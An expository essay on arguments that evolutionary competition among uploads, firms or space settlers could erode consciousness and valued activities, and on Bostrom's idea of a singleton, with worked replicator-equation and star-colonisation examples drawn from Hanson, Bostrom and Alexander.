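# Evolutionary competition and the case for a singleton

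## The three texts and the idea of a singleton

When members of a population copy themselves at different rates, the faster copiers come to make up more of the population. Biologists use this to explain how species change. Since the late 1990s, a few writers have extended the idea from animals to firms, states and minds running as software, and applied it to the far future of intelligent life. They ask whether a future dominated by whatever spreads fastest would include what people care about. Some answer that it may not, unless a single power stands above all the competitors and changes what the competition rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with one such power a *singleton*.

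Most of the argument comes from three texts of different kinds. The oldest is an economics paper by Robin Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which is dated July 1998 and circulated as a manuscript. Hanson (1998) modelled settlers who spread from star to star in a region where nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it. He concluded that, far enough from the starting point, the settlers at the front will mainly value whatever keeps them at the front. His immediate purpose was to bring economics into the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where astronomers had mostly relied on intuitions about how advanced societies behave. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the planetary-science journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper.

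In *The Future of Human Evolution*, a chapter in an anthology on death, Bostrom (2004) attacked the belief that evolution, which produced minds and then civilisation, will keep improving things. He described two futures in which competition keeps producing intelligent and complex forms of organisation while consciousness or enjoyment disappears, and he argued that if such a future is the default, only a singleton could prevent it. His conclusion depends on the default being that bad, and he wrote that "we have no strong reason either for or against this assumption".

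The third text, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), is an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander described what he called multipolar traps, in which competitors each gain by giving up something they all value, and everyone ends up worse off. He expected technology to weaken most of what now limits these traps. His remedy was a "Gardener" over the entire universe, an entity powerful enough to end the competition and committed to human values.

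The three authors differ on what to do. Hanson proposed no remedy and left property rights and other coordination among colonies to future research. Bostrom made a conditional argument but declined to draw a policy from it. Alexander wanted a singleton built. Neither Hanson's model nor Bostrom's chapter supports reading the next author's conclusion into it, though that is an easy mistake to make.

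### What selection needs

*The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives what is probably the most cited summary of natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes its three principles in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment. Parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the example of wolves. Long-legged wolves catch prey that they would otherwise narrowly miss, so genes for long legs leave more copies, and the cycle repeats. These changes would not accumulate if all the wolves had the same legs, if leg length made no difference to hunting, or if pups did not resemble their parents.

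The three principles don't require genes, so they can also apply to firms and states. Firms have routines, and some routines earn more than others. Profitable firms open branches that use the same routines, and other firms imitate them. States differ in how they tax and fight, and the stronger ones absorb neighbours or serve as models. Bostrom uses "reproductive success" in this broad sense, to cover biological reproduction, the copying of minds in software, and "in general the spread of forms of organizations".

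It is less clear than he suggests how far the extension holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) reports considerable debate, even within biology, about which entities selection acts on. The extension to firms and states is weakest on inheritance. A company can drop a routine within a year or copy one from a rival it isn't descended from, and a state that conquers another may end up governing more like the conquered one. Selection among firms and states is probably real but noisy, so an argument that depends on selection working reliably for a very long time is stronger for software than for governments.

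A custom that raises birth rates spreads only if enough children inherit it. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, in which the average woman had nine children. If all nine stay in the sect and marry within it, each generation is four and a half times as large as the last. If seven of the nine leave, the sect only replaces itself.

Small differences in growth can be enough, given time. If one type starts as 1 percent of a population and its numbers grow 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, it reaches half the population after about 460 years. That is slow by political standards, and much could happen in the meantime to change which type grows faster. Bostrom's worry about speed therefore depends on a technology that would shorten that time.

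The technology is *uploading*. In Bostrom's description, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan each slice at high resolution. Image-processing software then reconstructs a three-dimensional map of the brain's neurons, the connections between them and the strength of each connection. Finally, a large enough computer combines that map with models of how the basic elements work, and runs the whole brain as a program. The result is an *upload*, a mind in software. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Bostrom assumes that it will become possible but doesn't argue for a date.

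An upload would meet Lewontin's conditions unusually well. Inheritance could be close to perfect, because a computer can check a copy against the original before running it. Reproduction would take almost no time, and the copy would start as an adult. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If the copying type starts at the same 1 percent share and doubles every week while everyone else's numbers stay level, it reaches half the population in under seven weeks. Variation would come from learning, enhancement, and combining parts of different minds, all of which are much harder to police than copying errors.

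Selection also needs an environment that determines which types do well. For people, much of that environment is social, since laws, institutions and other people's attitudes affect who prospers and whose way of life spreads. An environment's *fitness function* is the rule that determines how fast each type spreads in it. Taxing or subsidizing large families, for example, would change the fitness function. Bostrom proposes that a singleton should deliberately set this rule everywhere at once.

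### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (1998) used the word "singleton" in a message to a mailing list, while admitting that he was still looking for a good definition. He wrote that a singleton need not have a single mind and could contain many independent ones. The idea had "more to do with global efficiency", so he thought Hanson's wasteful race for the stars could not happen under a singleton. Asked what a singleton would be efficient *for*, he answered that it might adopt any of a large number of goals, including letting everyone pursue their own without coercion.

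In the 2004 chapter, a singleton is a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, adds that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. These additions make the idea more demanding, since a body with only formal supremacy would not qualify.

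The examples cover a wide range:

- a democratic world republic, or a world dictatorship;
- a stable alliance of the leading powers;
- a superintelligent machine that no other entity can threaten or thwart;
- an upload that has become superintelligent and taken over the world;
- a civilisation whose members have all come to hold fundamentally the same values;
- a moral code that enforces itself.

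The moral code is the strangest item. Bostrom describes a code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. While few people hold it, people lose little by ignoring it. Once enough people hold it and can tell fairly reliably who complies, outsiders lose so much that joining is in their own interest, whatever they think of the code. It could then become universal. The code must also prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of the whole world, which a code that governs only table manners would not do. Bostrom holds that a universal code meeting this requirement and its followers together form an agency in the broad sense he intends, though no one gives orders.

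A superintelligent singleton could also look quite unlike a familiar government. It might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom cautions that although some singletons would have the faults of a large bureaucracy, others might not. A singleton could contain as much variety and disagreement as a liberal democracy does.

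Several things that resemble singletons don't meet the definition. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within reach, because it would still have rivals at the top level. A country with complete control at home is not one either if other countries can compete with it. The United Nations fails both of Bostrom's tests, because it can't tax the world's population or allocate territory, and its strongest members can defy it. But two powers so far apart that neither can ever affect the other could both be singletons, each in its own region.

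On Bostrom's account, the items on the list share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2021) describe the requirement in an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent". If anything able to solve global coordination problems counts as a singleton, then the claim that "only a singleton could solve this global coordination problem" is close to true by definition. The claim may still be worth making, because people can miss that a problem is global. But it gives no reason to prefer a world state to an enforceable treaty, or either of them to a machine. Most of what people would want to know before agreeing to a singleton depends on which kind it is.

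### Possible, likely, necessary, desirable

People who argue about singletons may be arguing about any of four claims, and evidence for one often does little for the others.

The most modest claim is that a singleton is possible. This is fairly safe for a single planet, because the definition is coherent and some of the examples are easy to picture at that scale. It is less safe for a civilisation spread over many stars, where an order may take years to arrive and rebels have that long to prepare.

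Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is the stronger claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is "more likely true than not". His main evidence is that people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder the centralised kinds. The historical trend seems like modest evidence, because a world of five very large political units would fit it about as well as a world of one. The number of sovereign states has also risen since 1945. Even if the hypothesis is true, the resulting singleton could be good or bad, since a world dictatorship would confirm it as fully as a world republic.

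A singleton can only be necessary for some end. For Bostrom, the end is to stop selection from removing what makes life worth living, if selection leads there. Hanson (2003) also made a claim about necessity. Replying on a mailing list to the suggestion that advanced life would naturally prefer to stay hidden and not spread, he wrote that nothing short of "unified control over the universe" amounts to taking over evolution in the long run. One can accept this claim about what control would require while hoping that nobody ever gets such control. A singleton could also be necessary without being sufficient, since one indifferent to consciousness could hold off every rival and still govern a world with nobody in it to benefit.

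The last claim, that a singleton is desirable all things considered, needs the most support. Someone who accepts that only a singleton could prevent the bad outcome must still show that the outcome is likely without one, that the singleton people actually got would prevent it, and that its dangers would be smaller than those it removed. Bostrom does not go that far. He writes in the 2005 note that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and that if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. He ends the 2004 chapter by saying that what policies make sense now is "a separate question", and by naming the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

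Alexander does make the last claim, at least for a singleton that shares human values. Hanson answers him in *Earth a Status Report*, writing that he sees no good reason to expect competition to end life, or creatures who value their experiences, more reliably than an "AI god" would. He points out that brains have evolved under competition for at least half a billion years, and he thinks those brains have on average had lives worth living. Hanson agrees with Bostrom that only unified control could take over evolution, but he does not conclude from this that anyone should build a singleton.

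## How selection could remove the traits people value

Bostrom's case for a singleton depends on his two bad futures being believable. Before describing them, he tries to weaken the common assumption that evolution will keep improving things.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom calls that assumption the *Panglossian view*, after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that this is the best of all possible worlds. People who hold this view point out that simple replicators gave rise to animals with minds, that language and reason followed, and that in the past few centuries people have become healthier, richer and better informed. They infer that evolution will keep moving in a good direction, whether it works through genes, ideas or technology.

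Bostrom's first objection is that the record may owe a lot to luck, and that people on Earth are poorly placed to tell. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before it produces anyone able to ask where they came from. Everyone who does ask lives on one of the remaining planets and finds an unbroken run of successes in their past. They would find the same run if life succeeded almost everywhere, so finding it gives them little reason to prefer either hypothesis. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*, because the conditions observers need in order to exist limit the evidence they can have.

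Bostrom allows that a closer look at the details of evolutionary history might get around the observation selection effect. The effect also doesn't apply in the same way to recent gains in health and wealth, since people needed brains and language to ask the question but didn't need antibiotics. Some philosophers hold that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would restore some of the evidence for optimism.

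The chapter relies more on Bostrom's other objection. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the process that produced it could now take a different direction. Bostrom sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler, and considers two scenarios in which intelligence keeps increasing while what people value disappears.

### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario begins with a few people who upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. An upload then has little reason to maintain its own arithmetic module when it can rent a better one to do its accounts. The same becomes true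 of language, and eventually of decisions about the upload's own life, because a specialised executive module can scan its goals and manage its assets to meet them. Some uploads still prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted.

This leaves an economy of modules and colonies of modules, some of it far more intricate than anything that exists now, but none of it conscious. Bostrom objects to the lack of consciousness, not to machines replacing humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He compares these machines to companies, which are complicated and can be very capable, but which people close down without guilt once they serve no one. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a small epileptic region from a brain harms nobody if the patient is better off.

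This could happen only if whole, human-like minds are not the most efficient way to organise thinking. Bostrom concedes that they might be. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, so closely that standard parts never work well. Since Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*, economists have similarly asked why a firm does some jobs itself when it could buy everything in. Coase's answer was that using the market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. Minds would likewise stay whole if it remained hard enough for separate modules to find and work with each other. Bostrom mentions this literature but doesn't review it, and says just that human-type minds may be optimal only under the constraints of human neurology. Those constraints would no longer hold on a computer, which can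 copy modules at will and send far more information between them than speech can carry.

The winning arrangement must also lack consciousness, and this is harder to assess. Members of a mailing list were already arguing about it when Bostrom announced the chapter there. Jeff Medina had written that engineering subjective experience out of a mind would gain nothing, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones, and he doubted that anyone could remove it from a mind intelligent enough to think about its own thinking. Michael Wilson (2004) replied that human subjectivity is a product of poor introspection, and that a design free of it would reach its goals more efficiently with the same computing power. Neither had evidence that would settle the matter, and there is still no accepted theory of consciousness that could. Bostrom does not need Wilson's strong claim, only the possibility that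 an arrangement of modules outcompetes whole minds and happens not to be conscious, which nobody seems able to rule out.

### All work and no fun

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious. Bostrom lists things that arguably give human life much of its meaning when people enjoy them for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and sport. People enjoy these things because doing so was adaptive for their ancestors, but it may not be adaptive in the future. Perhaps the fittest way to live will be to do repetitive, high-intensity work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", in which case anyone who took time to dance would fall behind.

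This scenario assumes less than the outsourcing scenario, because it doesn't depend on which machines are conscious or on technology for taking minds apart. It does assume that play, rest and company are of little use to an efficient worker. That empirical claim looks false, or at least exaggerated, for human minds as they are now. The scenario is more plausible for minds that someone has altered or that have been selected over many generations of copying.

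### Why present prosperity may not last

People today spend a great deal on leisure and nothing terrible happens to them, which seems to count against both scenarios. Bostrom answers that this is temporary. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him. Hardly any men do, because evolution gave people desires for sex and for raising children but little desire for reproductive success in the abstract. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom therefore says that human nature is in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that people's dispositions do not maximise their fitness in their current environment.

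Bostrom thinks this would correct itself if technology and society stayed as they are now. People might evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control, and cultural change might have the same effect faster than genetic change. Reproductive fitness already differs between groups. Bostrom cites a 2001 twin study of Western women in which university-educated women had 35 percent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling, while Roman Catholics had about 20 percent higher fitness than women of other religions.

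Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Malthus expected higher wages to lead to more surviving children, which would lower wages again. He seems to have been wrong, because the economy has outgrown the population for the past two centuries. Bostrom gives two reasons for this: people don't especially want large families, and human reproduction is slow, with each couple having at most about one child a year and each child taking about fifteen years to mature. Uploads could reproduce quickly by copying themselves, and only a few would need to want copies for the population to grow fast. The economy could not keep pace with unrestricted copying, and a welfare programme that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often, which is the Malthusian condition.

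Settling space would not change this for long. Even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of the time since it set out. That volume would grow eightfold from year 1 to year 2, but only by about 0.3 percent from year 1,000 to year 1,001. A population that doubles every week grows by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion every year. The doubling time hardly matters, because steady exponential growth eventually overtakes any polynomial growth.

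Hanson makes a similar calculation in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, and Hanson thinks they could not possibly support so much growth. Income per person must therefore stop growing at some point, and it will then fall as some groups keep having many children. Bostrom's forecast holds only if society puts no limits on reproduction, and Hanson's likewise holds only if no "strong central controls" prevent it.

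This explains why people can easily sustain art and consciousness now, but it doesn't directly show that either would disappear. A person with a large surplus can write poetry and still raise two children, whereas an upload that earns barely enough to pay for its hardware may have to choose between writing a poem and paying for next month's electricity.

### Would art and play survive as display?

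The disequilibrium can't be the whole explanation for poetry and dancing, because people were doing such things in the Pleistocene, when their behaviour was presumably much better adapted. Biologists often explain extravagant behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Jokes and feasts may likewise be hard-to-fake evidence of intelligence or wealth. If so, play might survive among uploads because it is reliable evidence of the player's qualities, even if it produces nothing else.

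Bostrom can't exclude this but has three doubts about it. First, many displays in nature evolved through sexual selection, and uploads copy themselves without sex. Second, advanced minds may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A lender today relies more on bank statements than on the applicant's watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the quality it claims. Third, a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything. Future displays might resemble a nightingale's song, but Bostrom says they could also resemble a toad's croak. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

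The point about auditing seems the most damaging of the three. An end to sexual reproduction would remove only some of the demand for display, because people also display to allies, employers and rivals, but direct inspection could undercut nearly all of it. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of uploads, Hanson (2016) expects something similar, with uploads showing off less than people do now because they are poorer and know each other better. He still expects some showing off, as groups of copies of the same person pay for their young members to do impressive things that many older copies can then boast about.

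### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and keep up activities worth doing for their own sake. People use "outcompeted" for two outcomes that he distinguishes. Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources to fitter rivals until none are left, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

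The *replicator equation*, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, makes the difference easier to see. In words, a type's share of the total changes at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the gap between that type's growth rate and the average growth rate. In symbols, if type *i* has share *xᵢ* and growth rate *rᵢ*, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where *r̄* is the average of all the growth rates, with each type weighted by its share. For only two types, let *x* be the share of the eudaemonic agents, *g* their growth rate and *h* that of their rivals. The average is then *gx* + *h*(1 − *x*), and the equation becomes

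dx/dt = −(h − g) · x · (1 − x)

Suppose the eudaemonic agents start with 99 percent of all resources and grow at a continuous rate of 2 percent a year, while their rivals grow at 3 percent. The average growth rate is 2.01 percent, so the eudaemonic share falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year, which few people would notice. The share falls fastest when the two groups are equal, at a quarter of a percentage point a year, and then the decline slows.

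The shares become equal when the ratio of the rivals' resources to the eudaemonic agents' reaches 1. This ratio starts at 1/99 and grows at the difference between the two rates, so after *t* years it is (1/99) · e^(0.01t). It reaches 1 when 0.01*t* equals the natural logarithm of 99, or after about 460 years, as for the 1 percent minority described earlier. After about 920 years, the starting shares have reversed. But the eudaemonic agents' resources grow at 2 percent a year throughout, so when the shares are equal they have e^(0.02 × 460), or about 9,800 times, what they started with.

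Resources can't grow like this forever, as the cube law for expansion shows. If the total is instead fixed, and scarcity lowers both growth rates by the same amount, the shares still follow exactly the same path, because the equation contains only the difference between the rates. But the amount the eudaemonic agents own now falls in proportion to their share, since the total no longer grows.

| Years | Eudaemonic share | Their resources if growth continues | Their resources if the total is fixed |
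|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | starting amount | starting amount |
| 460 | 50% | about 9,800 times as much | about half |
| 920 | 1% | about 96 million times as much | about a hundredth |

A group whose share is falling can still grow enormously, or it can eventually die out, depending on whether there is still room to grow.

Bostrom calls even the version without extinction a disaster because the rivals, which he compares to a fire, use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Whether this is right depends on where the rivals get their resources. While growth continues, the eudaemonic agents in the example grow at 2 percent whether or not the rivals exist. They lose out later, when they need resources that the rivals are already using. Bostrom adds in a note that strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents originally owned, but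 that the more efficient rivals would reach most unclaimed territory first. Hanson models this race for space.

How bad the loss is also depends on what one values. Someone who thinks twice as many good lives are twice as good will agree with Bostrom that a 1 percent share of the universe is a catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants a flourishing civilisation to exist somewhere could be satisfied with 96 million times the starting resources, provided nobody takes them away. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep those resources in the long run. If he is right, being outcompeted in the milder sense tends to lead to being outcompeted in the harsher one.

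### Could lives at subsistence be good lives?

Hanson accepts the Malthusian forecast but is much less troubled by it. In *This is the Dream Time* he writes that distant descendants living near subsistence will be "basically happy", though he says little about why. He thinks the present is unusual, a "dreamtime" in which people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and unadaptive values without suffering much for it. Fifteen years later he wrote on Overcoming Bias that, when he wrote the essay, he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

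Hanson gives a fuller defence in *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for a brain emulation, or upload). He assumes that brains can be copied and run at different speeds, but that no one understands them well enough to make more than limited tweaks. Once uploads of about a thousand different people are competing for jobs, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of renting the hardware. He expects most uploads to then be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, and to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

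The copies have low incomes, but they have no hunger, dirt or disease, and they spend their time in beautiful virtual surroundings. They were made from workaholics, and according to the book's introduction they love their jobs. Most can remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, and most remember plenty of recent leisure. Hanson thinks this future does well on a utilitarian count of how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. He also points out that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few centuries ago.

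In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, Alexander explains how an employer could give emulated workers memories of leisure. One copy of a worker takes a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of almost constant holiday, which may well put them in a good mood. But about 99.9 percent of the time that anyone lives through is work, so whether these lives are good depends almost entirely on what the work is like.

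The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that life as an upload would be pleasant. At Econlib (2016), he writes that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child will earn a subsistence wage like most animals who ever lived. He also asks why employers would not motivate uploads with pain. In his book, Hanson answers that employers rarely use pain in advanced jobs today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, and that where workers could not quit, as under Stalin, fear motivated even nuclear scientists. His reply seems right as far as it goes. The evidence linking happiness to productivity comes from people who can leave a bad job, so it may not apply to uploads whose employers also control their hardware. Hanson expects little slavery among uploads, because when wages are so low an owner gains almost nothing by not paying them. That removes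 one motive for slavery but doesn't guarantee that uploads could quit.

Hanson partly answers the all-work scenario, and his answer is strongest on what efficient work involves. Replying to Alexander's review in *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), he notes that breaks make workers more productive even when motivation is not the problem, and that a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task, he adds, often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex can help with. He also points out that Alexander himself holds a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and that few people would call such a life worthless. If efficient minds need rest and friends, competition keeps some of what is on Bostrom's list, though as a means to productive work. Hanson expects other items to fade, and says uploads may come to feel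 less inclined toward art, sex and parenting.

Alexander grants that a world where people are happy working eighteen hours a day because someone selected them for it is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds. He objects anyway, since *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food. He worries more that an employer could give every worker a permanent, precisely targeted stimulant that stops the mind from wandering, or take control of the worker's reward centre so that the worker enjoys whatever the employer wants done. The worker's contentment would then no longer be evidence that anything in their life was good. This is still a fine outcome if only felt happiness matters, but on a view like Bostrom's, where the activity has to be worth doing for its own sake, it is close to the worst version of the all-work scenario.

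Alexander also thinks that such tweaks lead from one of Bostrom's scenarios to the other. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a better algorithm. Each step raises profits. Then the shareholders become banks run by algorithms, and the customers become other such companies, until the whole economy grows without serving anybody. He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one staffed by fully tweaked uploads, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such uploads to be conscious.

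Hanson's defence helps much less here. A life at subsistence can be worth living only if someone is there to experience it, and the book mostly assumes that someone is. Hanson argues that brains are too complex to redesign, so uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. In the comments on Caplan's post, he makes the same point about consciousness, saying that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that one could cut out and leave the rest working. Tom West, another commenter, replied that people will probably understand the brain's parts far better by the time anyone can emulate a whole one. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario starts from that kind of understanding, after researchers have learned to separate a mind into modules.

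Hanson appeals elsewhere to half a billion years of evolved brains, which is useful evidence even though part of it is biased by observer selection. Any observer with a brain will find an unbroken line of brains in its own ancestry. The brains of bees and octopuses are free of this bias, since people could have existed without them, and their persistence suggests that competition often favours brains. But all of this evidence comes from conditions in which the parts of a brain could not be rented out separately.

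The book also covers only the beginning. Hanson expects the age of uploads to last one or two calendar years, with the economy doubling about once a month, although Caplan considers that growth rate wildly implausible. If that rate were right, a year or two would be long enough for selection to matter. In the worked example, if the eudaemonic agents doubled every month and their rivals still grew 50% faster, the time to equal shares would fall from 460 years to about thirteen months. Hanson says in his reply to Alexander that he offers no "long term assurances". When Caplan asked him to score possible futures out of ten, he gave 5 to reaching the age of uploads and 2 to humans continuing without any AI, but in his Econlib comment (2016) he said the first scored higher partly because it had a decent chance of continuing further. In *Choices*, the chapter that evaluates this future, he sets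 aside what comes after it.

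## How a race for unclaimed stars could waste their resources

The race for unclaimed territory is important because nearly all the matter anyone could ever use lies outside the solar system. Hanson built his 1998 model of that race mainly to explain why people see no aliens. The universe is more than ten billion years old and has an enormous number of stars, so if technological civilisations are at all common, some should have had time to spread across the galaxy. Astronomers have found no sign of them, an absence that the writer David Brin called the "Great Silence".

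Some astronomers thought that selection would favour restraint. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Hanson expected selection among settlers to work against restraint, at least at the front of an expanding wave, an idea he credits to a remark by Carl Feynman.

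### What the model assumes

In the model, ships called seeds land at a star, build a colony and later send out more seeds. Colonists vary in what they want, or their descendants' preferences can change, and each colony is free to act on its own preferences. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so the first seed to land there gets it. Technology no longer changes, which Hanson thinks plausible once physics is well understood and people have explored most of the possible designs. Separate waves of settlement start far enough apart that each passes through many generations before meeting another.

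Hanson says other assumptions would also be reasonable. The many generations give selection time to work, because a small difference in speed has to repeat at star after star before one lineage clearly pulls ahead of another.

### How fast the front can move

The core of the model is an expression for the number of surviving seeds that one colony delivers to the next region of stars:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

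The symbols mean the following:

- *G* is the expected number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey.
- *x* is the distance a seed travels before it lands.
- *T* is the time from one landing to the next.
- *v* is the speed of a seed, so x/v is the flight time and T − x/v is the time a colony spends growing before it launches.
- *R* is the amount of resources a colony has for seeds after growing for that long, once it has paid for its launching equipment.
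- *C* is the cost of one seed, which depends on its speed and how well protected it is.
- *A* is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive, on average. It rises with distance.

Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that by A gives the number that survive.

A lineage advances a distance x in every period T, so its average speed is x/T. To find the speed of the leading edge, Hanson looks for the plan that solves

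maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

A lineage dies out if G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, is below 1. If G is above 1 at the front, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther without dying out. They would pull ahead, and after enough generations their descendants would be the new front. This continues until nobody has any surplus left to trade for speed, at which point G equals 1. On average, only one seed from each colony at the front then survives, however many the colony launches.

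When a colony spends resources on anything other than seeds, it reduces R and has to wait longer or make shorter hops. Hanson therefore concludes that settlers at the front will mainly value staying there.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers, not Hanson's, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a colony that has grown for *s* years has resources R = (s/100 years)³, measured in seeds, so that C = 1. It can launch one seed after a century, eight after two centuries and 64 after four. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and A = e^(0.1x), with x in light-years, so collisions and breakdowns destroy about 63 percent of the remaining seeds every ten light-years.

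Setting G equal to 1 gives the longest hop a colony can make after a given wait, x = 30 ln(s/100). Each generation then takes s + 2x years.

| Wait before launch | Seeds launched | Length of hop | Time per generation | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 8 | 21 light-years | 242 years | 0.086 |
| 272 years | 20 | 30 light-years | 332 years | 0.090 |
| 400 years | 64 | 42 light-years | 483 years | 0.086 |
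| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 69 light-years | 1,138 years | 0.061 |

The best plan is to wait 272 years and hop 30 light-years. About 19 in 20 seeds die on the way, and the front advances at 9.0% of the speed of light.

Now suppose another lineage keeps half its resources at every star for art, research and leisure. Its best hop is still 30 light-years, but it needs 342 years to produce the same twenty seeds, so it advances at only 0.075 of light speed. It takes about 134,000 years to travel 10,000 light-years and arrives about 23,500 years after its rivals.

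A lineage that arrived late would lose very little if it had no rivals. Galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands, but in *The precipice* the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of 23,500 years would lose about five millionths of what people could otherwise reach. Rivals therefore take nearly everything the slower lineage loses in the example.

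### Tough seeds and long waits

Protecting seeds is very valuable because losses compound with distance. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it replaces A with its square root. In Hanson's example, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. In the worked example, a colony could replace its twenty seeds with four or five tougher ones, and it would gain as long as each tougher seed took less than about four and a half times the resources of an ordinary one. If the tougher seeds took no extra resources, the best hop would double to 60 light-years and the front would advance at 0.153 times the speed of light.

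Faster ships would help much less in this example. Even if seeds flew at the speed of light, the front would advance at only 9.9% of that speed, because settlers spend 272 of every 332 years growing at a star.

Hanson also shows that, when the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until their local growth has begun to slow. If a colony grew at a steady percentage rate and had no fixed costs, waiting twice as long would square the number of seeds. That is just enough to double the distance of each hop, so the average speed would stay the same. If growth were accelerating, a longer wait would always give a faster advance, so there is a best time to leave only once growth is slowing.

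If the first people to leave the solar system already had the preferences that selection favours, Hanson would expect them to wait until economic growth rates, which have risen over most of history, had begun to fall. A long time could therefore pass before anyone left.

### What burns and what is left

Hanson compares the wave of settlement to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons", turning kindling into ash but "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The kindling is whatever lets a colony grow quickly, such as asteroids that combine useful elements with good access to starlight. The trunks are resources whose benefits take too long to outweigh the effort of using them. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might be too slow.

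In the worked example, a colony at the front leaves when its growth has fallen to about 1.1 percent a year. A project with a lower return isn't worth staying for, however large it might eventually become. The model therefore does not predict that settlers consume everything.

Hanson's account had to leave some resources unused, because astronomers can still see them. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. Vast clouds of gas and dust also seem to be unused. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had predicted that settlers would exhaust all material resources behind them, which would mean that no wave of settlers has passed through this region. On Hanson's account, a wave could have passed long ago and missed the solar system.

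Few colonists would remain behind such a wave. Some would fall back through bad luck or delay, but Hanson assumes they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front and don't stay to build lasting civilisations. Later generations do, however, stay longer at each star and care less about being close to the front. As empty stars become scarce, they accept poorer ones and use more resources to find out which are still free. Some stars are never settled.

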